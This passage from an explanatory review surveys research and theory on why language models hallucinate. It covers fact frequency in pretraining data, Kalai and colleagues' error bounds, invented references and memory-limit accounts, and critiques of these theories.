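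To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As this share rose, both models more often found the exact formulas of materials first recorded after their training data ended. On unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more correct new formulas as the share rose, but also more wrong ones. Discoveries also increased when the number of different element combinations stayed fixed, so greater variety alone does not explain the increase. When the researchers repeated the second stage of training three or five times, calibration worsened and the relationship disappeared. Because they chose the share of combinations that occurred once, in their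 datasets it does not estimate what a random sample would have missed.

### Counting facts in real pretraining data

A few developers publish their pretraining data, so researchers can count how often a fact occurs in it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for Dolma, the corpus used to train the open model OLMo-7B. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both halves of each fact, such as France and its capital, Paris. After 400,000 training steps, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. The correlation was already strong at 30,000 steps.

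They also looked for the document count that best separates facts the model recalls from facts it does not. For English this was 108 documents, a cutoff that classified 82% of the facts correctly. Always predicting success would have done nearly as well, because the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly. The model recalled only seven of the English facts below the cutoff. In other languages, it often recalled rare facts because they were common in English, so a count in one language can understate how often a fact appeared in training.

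*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in models' internal representations. For some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, a simple linear operation on the representation of the first item yields the second. Such an operation was much more likely to exist when the paired items often appeared together in the training data. This held even early in pretraining.

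In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. They could not see the models' training data, so they used citation counts as a proxy for how often each paper appeared in it, after checking that highly cited papers occur more often in two open corpora. Their error rate, which counts both invented and missing names, was above 98% in all three models for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude. The prompt demanded a list of names and offered no way to abstain, so the models had to guess even where they might otherwise have declined.

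GPT-4o did much better when it only had to choose the right list of authors from four. For the least cited papers, its accuracy was 79% after correction for guessing, although it could hardly ever name the authors unaided. Zhong and colleagues conclude that in most failures the model has partly learned the answer but can't retrieve it. This fits poorly with the Arbitrary Facts model, in which a learner has either seen the answer or knows nothing about it. Part of the score may come from clues such as which names are common in a field, since accuracy fell, though it stayed far above chance, when an author in one of the wrong lists was replaced with a real collaborator of the first author.

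These studies support the general idea that rare facts cause more errors, but none of them tests Theorem 2. They show recall improving gradually over tens or hundreds of occurrences, whereas the theorem distinguishes only between present and absent facts. None computes a singleton rate and compares it with a base model's error rate. That would require recognising a fact in all its wordings across trillions of words, and existing tools mostly count strings. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, looks up three-token sequences in the open corpus RedPajama. This measures how familiar a wording is, but a fact that occurs once may consist entirely of familiar phrases.

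## Other causes of error, and objections to the account

Rare facts explain only some of the errors that language models make. A model can also be wrong about something that appears many times in its training data, or when the prompt itself determines the answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute many such errors to "poor models", meaning that either no model of the given design can represent the right rule, or one could but training did not find it.

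### Errors from poor models

Nachum and coauthors use a quantity from learning theory, opt(G), to measure how well a model design can do at best. Under any setting of its parameters, the model can be turned into an Is-It-Valid classifier that accepts responses with a probability above some threshold between 0 and 1. G is the family of all such classifiers, across every parameter setting and threshold, and opt(G) is the misclassification rate of the best one. If opt(G) is large, more training data will not help.

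Theorem 3 applies when each prompt has exactly one valid response, as in a multiple-choice exam without an "I don't know" option. Let C be the smallest number of choices that any prompt offers. Then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

This bound has no calibration gap and no ratio of valid responses to errors, so it is useful even with two choices. Neither term is necessary because the model cannot abstain, and any probability it does not put on the right answer goes to wrong ones.

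In the proof, Kalai and colleagues choose the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response with the probability the model assigns to it. On average, the classifier rejects the right answer with probability err and accepts a random wrong answer with probability at most err/(C − 1). Right and wrong answers each make up half of the Is-It-Valid task, so the average misclassification rate is at most (err/2)·C/(C − 1). At least one threshold does no worse than this average, so opt(G) is also at most (err/2)·C/(C − 1), which rearranges to give the theorem.

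Their example is the trigram model, a standard design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" are equally common, and the possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model gives the same probabilities after either. If it gives "her mind" probability q, it errs with probability 1 − q after the "She" prompt and q after the "He" prompt, for an average of 1/2. The theorem gives the same figure, since C = 2 and no classifier in G can do better than chance. Adding more copies of both sentences to the training text would not change this. A model that used more of the preceding words could get both right, but the amount of data such models need grows exponentially with the number of words they use.

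Letter counting is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in DEEPSEEK, and it always answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The prompt contains the word, so these errors don't come from a missing fact. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds one D. Assuming that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is the better model for this task. The task is hard partly because language models process text in chunks called tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. Both DeepSeek models had gone through post-training, so the comparison illustrates the idea of a poor model but does not test the theory on base models.

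Kalai and colleagues discuss three other causes of error. Some problems are too hard to compute. For example, if the training text always answers requests to decrypt a message with the correct decryption, a calibrated model that cannot break the cipher will almost always answer such requests wrongly. Some prompts are unlike the training data, such as a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Some training text is false, and models may repeat it.

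### Invented references

Invented references, such as the nonexistent cases that lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting in legal research, are harder for the theory to explain. The lower bound for references is low because most published works appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes, unless it is very recent. They conclude that invented titles are not statistically necessary and suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to encode many other kinds of information.

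Invented references could be classed as errors of a poor model, but it isn't clear that this label explains them. For a trigram model, one can work out opt(G) from the design before seeing any errors. There is no comparable calculation for a large Transformer and the world's published works. Without one, calling the model poor mostly restates the fact that it gets references wrong. If good parameters exist but training missed them, opt(G) is small and the theorem gives almost no bound.

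Two papers from 2026 try to derive such errors from limited memory. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider n questions, each with k equally likely answers and no pattern connecting them. A learner sees the answers to m of the questions but can store only b bits of information about them. Its expected error rate over all n questions is then

error rate ≥ (m/n)·ρ(b/m) + (1 − m/n)·(1 − 1/k)

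The last term comes from blind guesses at questions the learner never saw. The standard theory of lossy compression gives ρ(b/m), the lowest possible error rate on the questions the learner did see, with b/m bits for each. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold about 48 facts. A learner that has to fit 96 facts into the same 160 bits will get at least 26% of them wrong, even though it has seen them all.

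Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on random labels for made-up names. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. With a given adapter size, the error rate on training facts rose with the number of facts, and a larger adapter shifted the point at which this happened. They use adapter size as a rough proxy for memory, not as a measure of b.

Limited memory alone does not explain why a model confidently invents a reference when it could express doubt. Guo and Li (2026) address this question in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume a finite number of facts, all in the training data, and a vastly larger number of plausible non-facts. The model rates its confidence that each statement is a fact, and a logarithmic loss penalizes misplaced confidence. They prove that when memory is limited, the model with the lowest loss gives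 high confidence to every fact, the same high confidence to some non-facts, and zero confidence to the rest.

The simplest example is a filter that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the non-facts. It needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so ten bits per reference would reduce ε to about one in a thousand. If there were a million plausible fake references for every real one, the filter would still accept about a thousand fakes for each real one. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small Transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They argue that even a model with billions of parameters may have little memory for such facts, because training discourages pure memorisation and favours language and reasoning, which reduce the loss more.

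These results offer a mechanism by which a model could get facts wrong even after seeing them. The mechanism also fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could often recognise author lists it could not produce. But predicting how often a released model invents references would require knowing how much of its memory is used for references. Both papers also treat facts as random, although real titles and author lists follow patterns.

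### The assumptions behind the bounds

The Arbitrary Facts model allows only one wording per fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more wordings to mean more hallucinations but do not prove it. In Theorem 1, additional wordings can make the bound useless, because each wording counts as a separate response in the ratio max|V_c|/min|E_c|. The theorem's proof implies that 2·err_iiv − δ never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless once this ratio reaches 1. The table shows how easily this can happen.

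| Prompts and responses | Most valid responses to any prompt | Fewest errors for any prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdays in one format, one way to abstain | 2 | 364 | 0.005 |
| Birthdays with ten wordings per date, one way to abstain | 11 | 3,640 | 0.003 |
| Birthdays in one format, 400 ways to abstain | 401 | 364 | 1.1 |
| Birthdays in one format, plus a request for a poem with a million valid responses | 1,000,000 | 364 | 2,747 |

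Additional wordings don't weaken the theorem's lower bound on errors if right and wrong dates have equally many. However, English has countless ways to decline a question, and all of them count as valid responses, which does weaken the bound. Open-ended requests weaken it more, because the largest number of valid responses and the smallest number of errors can come from different prompts. In the last row, a model could get every birthday wrong, and the theorem still wouldn't guarantee that it makes any errors.

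One solution is to apply the theorem separately to each kind of prompt, provided that the calibration gap δ is small for that kind. Another is to count all wordings of an answer as one response. Kalai and Vempala similarly defined calibration over pieces of information in 2023, though they acknowledge that this may be intractable to measure. The argument that pretraining makes δ small also concerns the probabilities of texts, so it may not apply to meanings. The best evidence that it might is Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated on short answers grouped by meaning.

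The assumption that wrong answers far outnumber valid ones is reasonable for birthdays and citations but not for yes-or-no questions. Theorem 3 covers yes-or-no questions only if the model cannot abstain, so neither theorem gives a useful bound when "I don't know" is also a valid answer.

The sharp line between valid responses and errors is less of a problem for Theorem 1, which holds wherever one draws the line, as long as all the training text counts as valid. The 2023 framework is more rigid. Das and Srivastava explain that it counts a statement as a fact only if the statement can occur in the source of the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would be a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala also acknowledge that facts can overlap. For example, the fact that Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday implies a different fact, that Wilkins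 has eaten there at some point.

The least realistic assumption is that the training data consist of dialogues whose prompts follow the same distribution as the prompts the model later receives. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but say error rates may be even higher when it fails. That is plausible for strange prompts, but error rates can also be lower. In the earlier birthday example, Model A makes errors because 20% of the questions are about people missing from its training data. If users asked only about famous people who appear in that data, it would make no errors.

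The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review published the week after the paper's release, objects that the paper mentions unfamiliar prompts only in passing. Its example alters a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car accident and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son because "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version the mother dies, so the surgeon is the father, but models answer, for example, that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. The reviewer doubts that hallucinations will fall in any meaningful sense until researchers solve the general problem of unfamiliar prompts. The riddle shows a kind of error that the singleton rate cannot predict. But models also hallucinate on ordinary questions about birthdays and dissertations, and abstaining more often would reduce those errors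 even if altered riddles still confused them.

### Theories that do not assume calibration

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, replace calibration with breadth, the ability to produce every valid text missing from the training data. They treat the set of valid texts as an unknown "language" from a possibly infinite list of candidates. They ask whether a learner that receives more and more random examples of valid texts can eventually produce all the other valid texts without producing any invalid ones.

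Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and, for every number i, the set of all whole numbers except i. After any number of examples, some numbers have not come up. The learner cannot tell whether one of them is invalid or all of them are valid. If it produces all of them, it may produce an invalid one, but if it leaves any out, it may lack breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner cannot both avoid invalid texts and produce the full range of valid ones whenever valid examples alone are not enough to identify the right language, which is the case for most interesting lists of candidate languages. If a model produced exactly the valid texts, one could use it to identify the right language, which would contradict the assumption. The proof requires a procedure for deciding whether a model can produce a given text, and they show that one exists for any model that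 writes one token at a time. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had earlier shown that a learner can avoid invalid texts if it gives up producing the full range of valid ones.

This theory does not give an error rate, because a single invalid text counts against a model even if the model almost never produces it. Full breadth is also far more than developers need. Kalavasis and colleagues partly address this by proving a similar result for models that may miss a finite number of valid texts, provided that the set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. They show that the trade-off disappears if the learner also receives invalid examples labelled as such.

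Abbott also focuses on labels in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, a response to the company's summary. Abbott objects that pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false, so nobody should expect a model trained on it to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Abbott compares the model, which learns to produce fluent language, to a 3D printer that can make detailed objects but cannot judge whether they suit a purpose. The result on invalid examples supports Abbott's view that missing labels matter, but they are not the whole explanation, because the Is-It-Valid task has labels and a learner still cannot work out the birthdays of people absent from its data. The printer analogy also goes too far, since the calibration of base models on short questions shows that their training gives them some information about truth.

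Das and Srivastava replace calibration with a weaker property they call innovation, which a model has if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. They keep the two assumptions described earlier, that true statements are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With these, they separate whether a model must hallucinate from how often it does.

Let f be the largest possible number of facts and u the number of unseen statements. A model that innovates, meaning that it sometimes generates statements absent from its training data, has a nonzero hallucination rate with probability at least 1 − f/u. Conversely, any model that hallucinates also innovates, because the training data contain only true statements. A calibrated model innovates whenever its training data miss any facts, so calibration is only one way a model can come to hallucinate.

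How often the model hallucinates depends on its innovation rate, the total probability it gives to unseen statements. If f/u is one in a million, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of this total falls on false statements. However, when only the missing mass is known, Das and Srivastava can guarantee only that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the missing mass divided by f + 1. With a missing mass of 20% and a million facts, that minimum is one hallucination in five million outputs. The 2023 theorem gives a minimum close to 20%, but it requires the full regularity assumption.

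They tested the theory only on n-gram models, which generalise the trigram model to other numbers of words. In one experiment, they trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each output could be a review, and outputs that could not counted as hallucinations. The hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. But this test measures whether an output looks like a review, not whether it is true, so it is weak evidence about factual errors. Large models also produce many new, true sentences by rewording known facts or reasoning from them. Das and Srivastava suggest counting only outputs whose meaning is far from everything in the training data, which would exclude rewordings but not new conclusions.

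### What the theorems predict about released models

Zhong and colleagues' 2026 study of academic authorship, described earlier, shows that these theorems are far from predicting a chatbot's error rate. Even for the most cited papers, the error rate was 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The theory correctly predicts more errors about obscure papers, but so does almost any theory in which models learn from repetition. It does not predict the 36% error rate for the most cited papers. These papers appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate should be close to zero, and so should the lower bound on the error rate. The high error rate does not contradict the bound, but it needs another explanation, such as limited memory. The theory also does not explain why Claude's error rate was less than half that of the other two models on the same papers.

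All three models had gone through post-training, so there is no longer a reason to expect a small calibration gap. Without a small gap, Theorems 1 and 2 do not guarantee any errors. Theorem 3 suits this test better because it does not depend on calibration and the prompt demanded an answer. But calculating a number from it requires knowing opt(G) for lists of authors. If the prompt had allowed "I don't know", the models could have made far fewer errors without contradicting any of the theorems.
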